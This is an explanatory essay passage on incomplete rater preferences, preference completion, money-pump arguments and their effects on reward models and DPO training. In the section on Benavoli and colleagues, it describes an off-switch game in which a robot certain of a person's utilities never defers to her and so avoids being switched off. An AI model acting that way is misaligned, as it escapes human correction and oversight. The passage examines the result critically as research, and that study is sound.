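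In elections, the scale is less of a problem because a voting rule fixes how many points each position is worth. *Comparing Election Methods Where Each Voter Ranks Only Few Candidates* (2019) describes methods that choose the candidate whose lowest score across all possible completions is highest. If first place is worth two points and second place one, A+ gets at least one point from our rater, while A and B may get none. Choosing A+ on these grounds may be sensible when we know nothing more, but it doesn't show that she prefers A+ to B.

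### Predicting from other people's answers

The rules above use only the rater's own answers. Developers can also predict her preferences from other people's answers, as researchers often do when voters rank only some of the candidates.

*Drawing a Map of Elections* (2025) compares elections using a method that needs complete rankings without ties, so the researchers broke ties at random and extended incomplete ballots one candidate at a time. For example, if a ballot ranked only X first and Y second, they picked a random longer ballot that also began with X and Y, and copied its third candidate. If there was no such ballot, they added a random candidate. Doucette, Larson and Cohen, in *Conventional Machine Learning for Social Choice*, propose training standard machine-learning models to predict the missing parts of ballots from patterns in the rankings voters provided.

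Prediction works only if other people's answers contain the relevant information. In one survey, people had ranked only their six favourites from a much longer list of cities, so *Drawing a Map of Elections* filled in the rest at random. The completed survey closely resembled an election in which everyone votes randomly. The researchers think the random completion is partly responsible, although they hadn't noticed any particular structure in the original votes either. They write that a distance measure that works directly with partial rankings would be far better.

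The meaning of a gap also matters. When a voter leaves a candidate off her ballot, election researchers often assume that she ranks him last, tied with the others she left off. *Characterizations of voting rules based on majority margins* (2025) discusses another interpretation, in which he is incomparable to every other candidate, including the ones she ranked. A third possibility is that she has a definite opinion of him but stopped before writing it down. There is a further preference to predict only in this third case.

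Cailloux and Destercke express this distinction by asking whether incompleteness is an "absence of knowledge or knowledge of absence". Suppose we learn only that our rater prefers none of the three replies to A+. If we assume that she has a complete ranking without ties, we can conclude that she prefers A+ to B, but if her preferences may have gaps, we can conclude only that she doesn't prefer B to A+.

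Suppose, as before, that 56 of 100 raters choose A over B, 14 choose B and 30 can't compare them. A model trained on the decided answers gives A an 80% chance of being preferred. For a similar rater who has never seen the pair, A is a sensible guess. The developers can check it by showing her the two replies, and if she has a preference, the guess will be right about 80% of the time.

Suppose the developers use the same model to fill in the 30 undecided answers. If they record the most likely answer each time, all 30 become votes for A, and A's share rises to 86%, compared with 80% under deletion and 71% under half-votes. Drawing the 30 answers at random with the predicted probabilities would have much the same effect as splitting them in proportion to the decided votes. In either case, the developers can't check the predictions by asking the raters, who have already said they are undecided,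 and making them choose would only show what they pick under forced choice.

Developers usually test a predictive model by hiding some of the answers that people gave and counting how often the model predicts them correctly. If the hidden answers are all preferences, even a very high score provides no evidence about pairs that people couldn't rank. Training the model on undecided answers too would be more informative, because the model could then predict that a new rater won't be able to compare A and B.

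Some raters have a preference even when they leave a pair undecided. Doucette's thesis, *Social Choice for Partial Preferences Using Imputation*, notes that people may be "unwilling, or unable" to rank every option, and aims for completions that reflect their true preferences. A rater who skipped a long pair to save time may well have a preference that a model could predict. But if a rater read both replies carefully and found them incomparable, the gap is part of her true preferences, and filling it makes the ordering less accurate.

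### What holds under every completion

Developers can sometimes avoid picking a completion by looking for conclusions that hold under all of them. The only ranking shared by all of our rater's completions is A+ above A, which is the preference she started with. The full set of completions therefore contains the same information as her partial ordering, while any single completion adds rankings to it.

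Developers may be able to infer more of a person's preferences if they know something about how those preferences are structured. Cailloux and Destercke give the example of someone who prefers an option with marks of 0, 0 and 2 on three criteria to one with marks of 0, 4 and 0. If changing a mark that two options share doesn't affect which one she prefers, she must also prefer (3, 0, 2) to (3, 4, 0), even if nobody has asked her. But her answer doesn't settle how (1, 1, 1) compares with (0, 2, 2). Developers could safely fill in the first comparison and leave the second open.

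The range of positions that a reply can take is also informative. *Computing the Extremal Possible Ranks with Incomplete Preferences* (2020) studies how to find these ranges when many voters have partial orderings. Over our rater's three strict completions, they are:

| Reply | Best position | Worst position |
|---|---|---|
| A+ | 1 | 2 |
| A | 2 | 3 |
| B | 1 | 3 |

A+ and B can each come first in a completed ordering, but A never does. In 2005, Kathrin Konczak and Jérôme Lang introduced the terms "possible winner", for an option that wins under at least one completion, and "necessary winner", for one that wins under all of them. Here A+ and B are possible winners, and there is no necessary winner. *Spatial Voting with Incomplete Voter Information* (2023) notes that a necessary winner may not exist, whereas there is always at least one possible winner.

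A person's utility functions can rule out options that her ordering alone does not. Suppose reply C gets 5 out of 10 both for its financial advice and for helping the user reflect. Our rater can't rank C against A+ or B, so some completions of her ordering put it first. But A+ beats C if financial advice gets more than a third of the weight, and B beats C if it gets less than half. Every weighting meets at least one of these conditions, so C is never the best reply. Cailloux and Destercke describe a similar test for imprecise beliefs, proposed by the philosopher Isaac Levi. It keeps only the options that are best under at least one of the probability distributions a person considers possible.

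Possible and necessary winners are most useful when many people vote. On the second question of the kidney pilot by McElfresh and colleagues, the majority patient is a necessary winner, because that patient would have won by 48 votes to 14 even if everyone who flipped the coin had chosen the other patient. On the tenth question, both patients are possible winners, since the minority patient could have won by 40 votes to 22. These conclusions don't depend on why people flipped the coin, so developers don't have to interpret the undecided answers to find out whether they could change the result.

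With more than two options, finding possible or necessary winners can be hard. Xia and Conitzer (2014), in *Determining Possible and Necessary Winners under Common Voting Rules Given Partial Orders*, show that the difficulty depends on the voting rule and the kind of winner sought. Under rules that award points for each position, they can find necessary winners efficiently even when there are many options. They compare an option with one rival at a time, completing each ballot in the way that most favours the rival. A possible winner has to do at least as well as all its rivals under the same completion, and for many of these rules, deciding whether an option is a possible winner is NP-complete, which means that no known method solves every case efficiently. For some rules, the problem remains NP-complete even if each voter leaves only a few pairs unranked. But if the number of options is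 fixed and every vote counts equally, both kinds of winner can be found efficiently under any voting rule that is itself easy to compute.

Xia and Conitzer also point out that you can stop asking people questions once you find a necessary winner, because further answers can't change the outcome when an option wins under every completion. Developers who only need to know which of a few models people prefer could stop collecting comparisons then, and leave the missing comparisons and undecided answers as they are.

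## Whether completing someone's preferences corrects an error

Filling the gaps in a rater's ordering adds preferences that she doesn't have. That could still be justified if the gaps were mistakes. The argument that they are has two premises:

- A rational person has complete preferences.
- Choice data should represent what people would prefer if they were rational.

If both are true, developers who fill a gap are correcting the rater's answer.

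*Constructive Decision Theory* (2009) reports that people often defend completeness by saying that "people, in the end, make choices", but that decision theorists have seen completeness as a problem from the start. Leonard Savage, one of the founders of the field, worked with the relation "is not preferred to". This relation is complete by definition, because nobody prefers A to B and also B to A. But our rater's preferences then violate transitivity instead of completeness. She doesn't prefer A+ to B, or B to A, so transitivity would imply that she doesn't prefer A+ to A, but she does.

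### Trading down from A+ to A

Money-pump arguments are meant to show that people whose preferences break some rule can lose out by their own standards, even when they know every offer in advance. Ruth Chang suggested one against incomplete preferences in 1997. Suppose our rater wants career advice for herself and can keep only one reply.

1. She holds A+ and may swap it for B. She doesn't prefer A+ to B, so her preferences don't rule this out.
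2. She now holds B and may swap it for A. She doesn't prefer B to A, so she may swap again.
3. She ends up with A, which she likes less than the A+ she could have kept.

Since she prefers A+ to A, she would presumably pay a little to get A+ back, and then the swaps could start again.

The obvious reply is that she doesn't have to make either swap. Someone who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A wants to make each trade in a money pump, but our rater has no preference for B over A+ or for A over B. Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, calls this kind of pump "non-forcing" and admits that it is a poor way to exploit anyone. If the rater stops after the first swap, the exploiter has only traded B for A+.

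She can also adopt a policy that rules out the loss. In *There are no coherence theorems*, Thornley (2023) proposes never choosing an option that is worse, by one's own preferences, than one already turned down. After giving up A+ for B, our rater would refuse to swap B for A.

Thornley shows that this policy never makes her act against her preferences, as long as her strict preferences are transitive, she knows what offers are coming, and she can predict her own later choices. Suppose the policy forbids an option Y because Y is worse than A+, leaving her only Z, which is worse than Y. By transitivity, Z is also worse than A+. All her remaining options would then be worse than A+, so she would have foreseen this and kept A+.

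### Staying put

In *Knightian decision theory. Part I* (2002, first circulated in 1986), the economist Truman Bewley gives a different answer by adding an assumption he calls inertia. Under this assumption, a person keeps what she has, or continues with her existing plan, unless she prefers the alternative. Our rater can't rank B against A+, so she keeps A+ and the swaps never begin. If someone offers her A++, which she prefers, she takes it and it becomes the new status quo.

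Bewley treats inertia as an extra assumption that is consistent with rationality but not required by it. He says that choosing something incomparable to the status quo would be just as rational. On his definition, a person is rational if she does the best she can to further her own interests and values. If these don't rank two options, neither choice can go against them. *Small amendment arguments* (van Hees, Jitendranath and Luttens, 2025) similarly concludes that small-improvement arguments need not reveal a problem for the possibility of rational choice.

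Inertia works better for people who already have one of the options, such as a job, than for raters, because someone comparing two replies on a screen usually has no status quo. If she treats the reply she reads first as the status quo, her picks will depend on the order in which the form shows the replies.

### A pump that forces the loss

Gustafsson agrees that a careful person can escape the simple pump, but he thinks she has to do it by refusing the first swap. Suppose she swaps A+ for B and then B for A. It is irrational to end up with A when she knew she could keep A+, so at least one of the swaps must have been irrational. The second wasn't, because A+ was already gone and she had no preference between A and B, so the first must have been. Gustafsson adds that whether a choice is rational can't depend on what the person actually does later, so she shouldn't swap A+ for B even if she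 would then have kept B.

This leads him to a rule of precaution. If moving on to a later choice could leave you with a worse version of what you can have now, and couldn't leave you with anything better, take what you can have now. Gustafsson then constructs a series of offers in which following this rule guarantees a loss. Let A− be reply A with a second error, and B− be B with a small flaw. Suppose our rater can't rank any of the three versions of A against either version of B. She starts with A+ and knows that she will get these offers, in order, until she accepts one:

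| Offer | If she accepts | If she refuses |
|---|---|---|
| First | She gets A. | She gets the second offer. |
| Second | She gets A−. | She gets the third offer. |
| Third | She gets B. | She gets the fourth offer. |
| Fourth | She gets B−. | She keeps A+. |

She works out what to do by starting from the last offer:

- At the fourth offer, she can't rank B− against A+, so she might take either.
- At the third, accepting gives her B. Refusing might leave her with B−, which is worse than B, or with A+, which isn't better than B. The rule tells her to accept.
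- At the second, she therefore has a choice between A− now and B later. She can't rank them, so she might take either.
- At the first, accepting gives her A. Refusing might leave her with A−, which is worse than A, or with B, which isn't better. The rule tells her to accept.

So she gives up A+ for A at the very first offer, although she could have kept A+ by refusing all four.

Thornley's policy blocks this pump too. She won't take B− after refusing B, so she can safely refuse the third offer. She also won't take A− after refusing A. She can therefore turn down every offer and keep A+.

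Gustafsson would object that the policy lets options the rater can no longer have affect her choice. He assumes that only the options still open to her matter, and compares caring about the others to caring about sunk costs. The comparison isn't very convincing in this case, because people who care about sunk costs often act against what they now prefer, as when someone sits through a bad film because she paid for the ticket. Our rater has no preference between A+ and B−, so she can use her memory of refusing B to choose between them without acting against what she now prefers. Gustafsson also argues that sticking to plans has its own problems once we spell out how it works.

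Gustafsson's rule also forbids our rater to swap A+ for B even if she is certain that she would then keep B. He grants that this may seem puzzling, but replies that his argument assumes nothing about what she expects to do. Someone who finds the swap harmless could just as well reject the argument because it forbids the swap.

### When chance decides the offer

A case without any swaps is harder for Thornley's policy. Suppose our rater chooses between replies A and B+ if a coin lands heads, and between A+ and B if it lands tails. She can't rank either pair, so she might choose A after heads and B after tails. That plan gives her an even chance of A or B. The opposite plan gives her an even chance of A+ or B+, which is clearly better. The policy doesn't rule out the worse plan, because she makes only one choice and so has turned nothing down beforehand. Inertia could even lead her to the worse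 plan, if she already has A when the coin lands heads and B when it lands tails.

She can avoid this by choosing a whole plan before the toss. Bewley similarly requires people who can foresee their options to choose a plan that no other plan beats. Inertia affects only which such plan they choose.

Planning ahead partly supports the case for completeness. Our rater's utility functions gave financial advice between 30% and 70% of the weight. If she can also randomize between plans, it follows mathematically that any plan is best under at least one weighting in that range, provided she prefers no other plan to it. So within one plan she can act as though she had complete preferences. But different plans can be best under different weightings, and the argument gives no reason to choose one over another, so developers couldn't use it to decide whether to record A above B or B above A.

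Tarsney, Lederman and Spears (2024), in *Share the Sugar*, also use a coin to argue for completeness, but their argument is about which outcomes are better, not what a person prefers. Suppose that an artist's life and a banker's life are incomparable, and that a slightly improved artist's life is still incomparable with the banker's. The coin determines how two people will live:

| | Heads | Tails |
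|---|---|---|
| First lottery | One is an artist and the other a banker. | They have each other's lives instead. |
| Second lottery | Both have the improved artist's life. | Both are bankers. |

The second lottery seems better, because each person has the same chance of being a banker and otherwise gets a better artist's life. But neither of its outcomes is better than either outcome of the first lottery. Tarsney and colleagues find it very plausible that one lottery can be better than another only if at least one of its outcomes is better than at least one of the other's. If we accept that principle and still think the second lottery is better, we must give up the claim that the lives are incomparable.

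They recognize that people who believe in incomparability will probably reject the principle instead. Anyone who represents incomplete preferences with a set of utility functions can easily reject it. If we add up the two people's utilities, the second lottery has a higher expected total under every function in the set, even though the functions disagree about the individual outcomes. The argument therefore challenges some accounts of incomparability, but not the one we used for our rater.

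### Are there coherence theorems?

Thornley was responding to people in AI safety who had claimed for about fifteen years that certain "coherence theorems" prove that an agent risks pursuing a dominated strategy unless it can be represented as maximizing expected utility. A strategy is dominated if another available strategy is better in some respect the agent cares about and worse in none. An agent with incomplete preferences can't be represented this way, so such a theorem would strongly support the first premise.

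Thornley reviewed the theorems cited as evidence that people with incomplete preferences are liable to pursue dominated strategies, and concluded that none of them shows this. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem and Savage's theorem both assume completeness, and neither is about dominated strategies. Dutch book arguments show that people with certain beliefs will accept bets that lose money overall, but they don't restrict what people prefer. The complete class theorem is about dominated policies, but it assumes complete and transitive preferences.

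Money-pump arguments might show that rationality requires complete preferences, but they aren't theorems, because they rely on assumptions that one can reasonably deny. Thornley also points out that Gustafsson's arguments for the other axioms of expected utility assume completeness. If Gustafsson's argument for completeness fails, those arguments don't establish the other axioms for people with incomplete preferences.

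One response is that these theorems are about behaviour, and that someone who follows Thornley's policy behaves as if her preferences were complete. After giving up A+ for B, she always keeps B when offered A. This response is right about a single series of choices. But if she had started with B+ and given it up for A, the same policy would make her keep A when offered B. Her choice between A and B depends on what she has turned down, so no single ranking of the replies describes it. Nobody can recover that history from a dataset that contains only the last comparison.

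### Representing a person and improving her

Even if Gustafsson is right that our rater's preferences are irrational, a dataset that ranks A above B still misrepresents them. Whether developers should correct her preferences depends on what the data are for. Cailloux and Destercke distinguish descriptive models, which reflect how someone behaves, from normative ones, which represent how that person ought to choose. They give the example of a recruiter who discovers that past hiring was biased against some social group and therefore wants a model that departs from the records.

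The recruiter knows which way to correct the data because she knows the direction of the bias. Developers who find a gap in a rater's preferences between A and B know only that the rater has to fill it somehow if completeness is required, and any of the completions described earlier would satisfy that requirement.

Gustafsson thinks a rational person only needs to be disposed to rank two options if she compares them. She doesn't need an opinion about every possible pair in advance, just as a calculator can add two numbers without having stored their sum. This supports predicting comparisons a rater hasn't made, but our rater has already compared A and B without arriving at a ranking.

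Economists face a similar problem when they try to promote people's welfare by giving them what they prefer, since people's choices often depend on how they are asked. Cailloux and Destercke describe an experiment about a polluted beach, in which one programme would clean the whole beach for $750,000 a year and another would clean part of it for $250,000. When 104 people chose directly, 48% picked the full clean-up. Another 170 people filled in a missing cost with the amount that would make the two programmes equally attractive. Their answers implied a preference for the full clean-up in only 12% of cases.

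A common response to departures from standard theory is to treat them as mistakes and reconstruct what people would have chosen if they had reasoned correctly. In *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016) call this "preference purification" and argue that it implicitly treats a human being as an inner rational agent trapped inside a psychological shell. Purifying the answers in the beach experiment would require deciding which method revealed the inner agent's preference, or how to correct both answers. If people worked out how much they cared about the beach only when asked, there may have been no earlier preference to recover.

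The critique applies at least as strongly to gaps. If our rater had misread a sentence in reply A, we could ask what she would have preferred if she had read it properly. But if she has understood both replies and doesn't know how to weigh them, there is no such mistake to correct. Better reasoning might lead her to a view, but we can't assume it would, or say in advance which view.

Not everyone who defends purification accepts this description of it. In *On the Econ within* (2016), a reply to the philosopher Daniel Hausman, Infante and colleagues acknowledge that he doesn't fully endorse the approach they criticized. The most promising defence is in *The Econ within or the Econ above*, which separates procedural rationality (roughly, how well someone reasons) from structural rationality (roughly, whether her attitudes fit together). If purification aims at structural rationality, economists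 can look for a coherent version of the attitudes the person has, without assuming an inner agent who had the right preferences all along.

This is a good answer for someone who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, because she can't keep all three preferences and be coherent. It is less helpful to developers who want to fill gaps in a rater's preferences. They would first have to show that a gap is a kind of incoherence, which returns to the dispute over money pumps, and then explain why one completion represents the rater better than the others.

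Developers have a better case for completing the rater's preferences if she ranks the options herself. They could show her the comparison again, point out that her answers leave A and B unranked, and ask whether more thought changes her mind. If she decides that financial advice matters more, they can record a new preference with her agreement. If she still can't decide, they have no better evidence for a ranking than before.

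### Having to choose anyway

Even if nobody can rank replies A and B, a chatbot normally has to send the user one of them. This is probably the best reason for completing an ordering, and it doesn't depend on anyone being irrational. Developers can choose the shorter reply, pick one at random or follow a company policy without claiming that the rater preferred it.

Thornley calls "the agent has to choose something" a bad argument for completeness, because a person can choose arbitrarily between options she can't rank. Bewley objects more generally to defining preference as choice, because that would imply that people do what they want even when someone threatens them with violence. The same objection applies to a rater who must press one of two buttons, though she is under much milder pressure.

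Bewley also thinks erratic choices between incomparable options aren't a sign of irrationality, because the person isn't pursuing any goal by making them. The person looks irrational only when someone tries to infer fixed goals from those choices. Developers do much the same when they fit a single score to every reply.

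## Effects on reward models and fine-tuned models

A reward model has to give B a score, even though our rater can't rank it against A or A+. Suppose she compares each pair of replies equally often and always has to pick one. She picks A+ over A every time, and she picks B half the time when it is in the pair.

### Scoring A, A+ and B

In these data, A+ does exactly as well as A does badly, so we can set the scores of A+, B and A to $x$, 0 and $-x$. Under the Bradley–Terry model, A+ then beats A with probability $\sigma(2x)$ and beats B with probability $\sigma(x)$. The best fit makes each reply's expected number of wins equal to its actual number. If the rater makes each comparison once, A+ wins 1.5 times on average, so

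$$\sigma(2x) + \sigma(x) = 1.5,$$

which gives $x \approx 0.76$.

| Comparison | Rater's choices | Fitted model |
|---|---|---|
| A+ over A | 100% | 82% |
| A+ over B | 50% | 68% |
| B over A | 50% | 68% |

The model underestimates the one preference she has and predicts two that she doesn't have. Collecting more data in the same proportions doesn't help, because no other set of scores fits better. Changing the proportions can strengthen the two false preferences. If the dataset has ten times as many comparisons of A+ with A, $x$ rises to about 1.67. The model then predicts that A+ beats A 97% of the time, which is closer to the truth, but also that A+ beats B 84% of the time.

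Half-vote coding gives the same fit. The loss for a label of $(\tfrac12, \tfrac12)$ is the average of the losses for the two possible winners, so a half-vote has the same effect as a large number of forced choices that split evenly. The two methods differ when there are few choices. If the rater compares each pair only once, her choices form a cycle one time in four. Each reply then has one win, so the best fit gives all three the same score and loses even her preference for A+ over A. Otherwise, her choices form a strict ranking, and the loss keeps falling as the scores move further apart. With half-votes, the result at least doesn't depend on her arbitrary picks.

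Deletion leaves only the choice of A+ over A, which is consistent with any score for B. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes what a reward model infers as "underdetermined outside the coverage of the data". But a reward model is a neural network that scores any text it receives, so it still scores B, using what it learned from other comparisons. If raters elsewhere tended to prefer replies with detailed calculations, B might score three points below A, and the model would predict that raters will choose A over B 95% of the time. Deletion therefore avoids recording a false tie, but the model still ranks the two replies.

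### From a small gap to a large one

A gap of 0.76 may seem harmless. However, *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) points out that later training can magnify errors that look minor in the reward model. In RLHF and DPO, $\beta$ controls how closely the trained model $\pi$ stays to the model it started from, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. If training reaches its theoretical optimum, then

$$\pi(y|x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta},$$

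where $x$ is now the prompt. The odds of producing A+ rather than B are therefore multiplied by $e^{0.76/\beta}$. With $\beta = 0.1$, a common setting for DPO, this factor is about 1,900. A model that started out producing the three replies equally often would end up producing A+ more than 99.9% of the time. Training rarely gets that far in practice, but it moves the model in this direction.

Users who share the rater's view lose nothing by getting A+ on any one occasion, since they don't prefer B. People who would have preferred help with reflection do lose out, as does anyone who asks several times hoping to see different approaches. If A+ and B had equal scores, training would leave the odds between them unchanged from the original model.

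### When a consistent person looks erratic

Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, prove that someone forced to choose between incomparable options can look less rational than she is. They assume that she has two utility functions and makes each forced choice using a weighted average of them. For each choice, she draws a new weight for the first function from a beta distribution with mean $t$. The weight varies less when the parameter $s$ is larger.

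Let $\Delta_1$ and $\Delta_2$ be the amounts by which reply $y_1$ beats reply $y_2$ under the two functions. If $s$ is large, she picks $y_1$ with a probability of approximately

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{t\Delta_1 + (1-t)\Delta_2}{\tau\,|\Delta_1 - \Delta_2|}\right), \qquad \tau = \sqrt{\frac{t(1-t)}{s}},$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. Someone with a single utility function and normally distributed errors follows a formula of the same form. A system that learns from her choices could therefore take her for such a person, whom Benavoli and colleagues call bounded-rational. The main difference is that the size of her apparent errors depends on the pair, and is largest when the two functions disagree strongly.

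Suppose $t$ is one third and $s$ is 20 for our rater, whose utilities were 7.2 and 4.8 for A+, 6.5 and 4.5 for A, and 3.8 and 6.2 for B. She then picks A+ over B about 65% of the time and B over A about 69% of the time. If her errors were the same size for every pair, these figures would imply that she picks A+ over A about 82% of the time. In fact she picks A+ every time, because it is better than A whatever the weight.

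Benavoli and colleagues apply the result to a game about supervision. A robot that aims to do what is best for a person has a plan that might help her. It can carry out the plan, do nothing, or defer to her and let her either allow the plan or switch the robot off. If the robot is certain of her utilities and treats her as prone to error, it never defers, because deferring only gives her a chance to make the wrong decision. Yet she may have been rational and simply had no way to report on the form that she couldn't rank two options. If she is rational and can report this incomparability, deferring is never worse for the robot than acting alone. Benavoli and colleagues conclude that current alignment procedures are "flawed from the start".

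That conclusion is stronger than the proof supports. The rater looks erratic only if her weights vary, not if she always settles hard cases in favour of financial advice. The conclusion also requires the robot to be certain of what she wants, and the learner to mistake changes in her weights for errors, which a model with two utility functions could avoid. In the basic version of the game, with one utility function, Benavoli and colleagues show that a robot with some uncertainty may do best to defer even to an error-prone person. In their 1,000 simulations of that version, a robot that relied on a single best estimate never deferred.

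Real raters also make ordinary mistakes. According to the same paper, a robot that is certain of an error-prone person's utilities has no reason to defer to her, even if she can report that two options are incomparable. Rating forms that allow this answer would therefore remove one source of apparent irrationality, but the robot would still need to represent its uncertainty about her utilities.

### Giving ties a probability

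Developers can replace the Bradley–Terry model with one that has three outcomes: a win for either reply, or a tie. Two extensions of this kind are more than fifty years old. Rao and Kupper proposed the first in 1967. If the replies have scores $r_1$ and $r_2$, and we write $\lambda_1 = e^{r_1}$ and $\lambda_2 = e^{r_2}$, the probabilities are

$$P(y_1 \text{ wins}) = \frac{\lambda_1}{\lambda_1 + \nu\lambda_2}, \qquad P(\text{tie}) = \frac{(\nu^2-1)\,\lambda_1\lambda_2}{(\lambda_1+\nu\lambda_2)(\lambda_2+\nu\lambda_1)}.$$

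Davidson proposed the second in 1970:

$$P(y_1 \text{ wins}) = \frac{\lambda_1}{\lambda_1+\lambda_2+2\nu\sqrt{\lambda_1\lambda_2}}, \qquad P(\text{tie}) = \frac{2\nu\sqrt{\lambda_1\lambda_2}}{\lambda_1+\lambda_2+2\nu\sqrt{\lambda_1\lambda_2}}.$$

In both models, a larger $\nu$ makes ties more common. Ties never happen when $\nu = 1$ in the Rao–Kupper model or $\nu = 0$ in Davidson's, and both models then reduce to Bradley–Terry. Chen and colleagues explain that Rao and Kupper imagined a judge who declares a tie when the difference she perceives falls below a threshold. Davidson wanted to keep the ratio of the two win probabilities at $\lambda_1/\lambda_2$, as in Bradley–Terry, and to make the probability of a tie proportional to the geometric mean of the win probabilities.

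Each reply still has only one score, and ties are most likely when two scores are equal. Chen and colleagues set $\nu$ to 3 in the Rao–Kupper model and 1 in Davidson's, which gives equal replies a 50% chance of a tie. If one reply leads by three points, the chance falls to 11% in the Rao–Kupper model and 30% in Davidson's. Such models can predict that A and A+ will both often tie with B only if both scores are close to B's, and therefore close to each other.

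Suppose our rater can now answer "tie", and does so whenever B is one of the two replies. Davidson's model with $\nu = 1$ gives A+, B and A scores of about 1.51, 0 and −1.51. It predicts that A+ ties with B 43% of the time and beats it 46% of the time, although the rater never chose A+ over B. It also predicts that A+ beats A only 67% of the time. These scores are exactly twice those from half-vote coding, and this is no coincidence. If $d$ is the gap between the scores, Davidson's probabilities with $\nu = 1$ are

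$$P(y_1 \text{ wins}) = \sigma(d/2)^2, \qquad P(\text{tie}) = 2\,\sigma(d/2)\,\sigma(-d/2).$$

In this special case, the tie model's loss for a win or a tie is therefore twice the half-vote coding loss at half the gap, plus a constant, so the tie model is equivalent to half-vote coding on a different scale.

Developers can also estimate $\nu$ from the data. Both models can then fit our rater's answers about these three replies as closely as we like. They do this by placing B midway between A and A+ and using a threshold wider than the distance from B to either but narrower than the distance between A and A+. This is Luce's semiorder again, so it fails if the rater notices a second improvement, A++, and still can't rank it against B. The whole dataset also shares a single $\nu$, so a value that suits hard comparisons predicts too many ties on easy ones.

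A tie therefore represents indifference better than it represents incomparability. Ties also complicate training on longer rankings, even when people do rank replies on a single scale. *Divergence based Ranked Preference Alignment for LLMs* (2026) lists ties as a challenge, along with majority preferences that form a cycle.

### Training on tied pairs

Chen and colleagues tested both tie models in DPO on translation and summarization. For translation, they had a language model produce 32 English versions of each sentence and scored them with BLEURT, an automatic measure of translation quality. They used the highest- and lowest-scoring versions as a clear pair and the two different versions with the closest scores as a tied pair. This gave roughly 16,000 pairs for Chinese and 800 for French. For summarization, they started with an existing set of human comparisons. For each prompt, they chose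 as the tied pair the one whose summaries a model already trained by DPO rated most similarly.

Adding tied pairs to ordinary DPO made the trained models perform worse at nearly every distance from the original model. When DPO used either tie model, models trained with the added pairs performed about as well as those trained only on clear pairs and stayed closer to the original model.

The table shows how leaving out ties affects scores on unseen translations. It gives the average gap in score between the better and worse translation, with its standard deviation, for models trained with $\beta = 0.1$.

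| Training | Gap on clear pairs | Gap on tied pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO, clear pairs only | 8.2 ± 12.0 | 0.7 ± 13.2 |
| Ordinary DPO, clear and tied pairs | 2.4 ± 3.3 | 0.4 ± 4.8 |
| Rao–Kupper version, clear and tied pairs | 2.9 ± 4.3 | 0.0 ± 1.3 |
| Davidson version, clear and tied pairs | 4.6 ± 5.8 | 0.0 ± 2.0 |

The model trained only on clear pairs has an average gap near zero on tied pairs because large gaps in both directions cancel out. A gap of 13 points means a predicted preference of more than 99.99%. Chen and colleagues found that this model gave most tied pairs a probability close to either 0 or 1. When they used the gaps to classify pairs with the Rao–Kupper formula, 33% of the tied pairs were correctly classified as ties, compared with 72% for the model trained with the Rao–Kupper version. These results are the best available evidence that deleting close pairs doesn't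 produce a neutral model.

The experiment is still evidence about indifference, because the translations tied when an automatic score rated them almost equally, and no rater had hesitated between them. The comparison with ordinary DPO is also a little unfair, because those runs labelled the translation with the slightly higher score as the winner of each tied pair. Since the Davidson version used $\nu = 1$, its loss is equivalent to half-vote coding with half the value of $\beta$. The experiment therefore supports recording these pairs as ties, but it doesn't show that developers need a special model to do so.

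Liu, Ge and Zhu (2024), in *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties*, ask what happens if the Rao–Kupper model is true but raters have no tie button. They assume that raters who would have declared a tie pick either reply with equal probability. A Bradley–Terry model fitted to unlimited data of this kind then learns the probability of a win plus half the probability of a tie, which is what half-vote coding would give. If the true gap is $d$, the fitted gap is

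$$\hat d = d + \log\frac{2\nu + (1+\nu^2)e^{-d}}{1+\nu^2+2\nu e^{-d}}.$$

With $\nu = 3$, a true gap of 1 shrinks to 0.77 and a true gap of 3 to 2.54. The reduction never exceeds $\log\frac{1+\nu^2}{2\nu}$, which is 0.51 here. This is a point in favour of forced choice, because if people rank everything on one scale and split their ties evenly, forcing them to choose weakens the measured preferences without reversing any. Neither condition holds for our rater if she has several utility functions and lets one of them decide most of the time.

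Liu and colleagues also developed a correction that restores the larger gaps without collecting any ties. They tested it on HH-RLHF, Anthropic's public dataset of over 160,000 forced comparisons of chatbot replies. For a very small language model, accuracy on unseen comparisons rose from 53.3% to 60.4% with the best value of $\nu$. When they trained a larger model, two other language models used as judges chose its replies over those from ordinary DPO in 55.8% and 53.7% of the cases where they picked a winner. These results suggest that the correction helps, but not necessarily because the raters had wanted to declare ties. Meta's method for Llama 2 also adjusts the loss in this way, to produce larger gaps where raters stated strong preferences.

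Liu and colleagues also tested the effect of training on ties. Human labels were too expensive, so they used two language models to label whether the replies in each pair were equally good. Llama 3 labeled 847 pairs as ties and Qwen2 labeled 3,553, about 0.5% and 2% of the dataset. Liu and colleagues then compared ordinary DPO with a version that uses the Rao–Kupper model, on training sets with different shares of ties. The judge preferred the Rao–Kupper version's replies more often as the share of ties increased, and that version had a clear advantage when every pair was a tie.

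That last result is less impressive than it sounds, because training only on ties should leave the model unchanged. DPO starts with a gap of zero for every pair, and the loss for a tie is already at its lowest there. The comparison shows that an unchanged model did better than one trained to favour the recorded winners of tied pairs, and deleting those pairs would also have left the model unchanged. The labels also came from a yes-or-no question about equality, so they don't show whether anyone found the replies incomparable. Liu and colleagues acknowledge the lack of human-labelled ties as their main limitation.

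### When raters disagree with one another

*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) examines human labels in two datasets. In MultiPref, four people judged each of 10,000 pairs of replies. In NVIDIA's HelpSteer2, three to five people scored both replies in each of 12,000 pairs. Raters preferred different replies in 39% of the pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2, leaving aside pairs where everyone declared a tie or had only a slight preference.

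Zhang and colleagues read samples of these pairs to find out why people disagreed. Reply length contributed to 38% of the disagreements in MultiPref and 44% in HelpSteer2. Other common causes were formatting and ambiguous prompts. Errors in the replies contributed to 14% and 24%, respectively. Most of the disagreement therefore seems to reflect what different people want, not carelessness.

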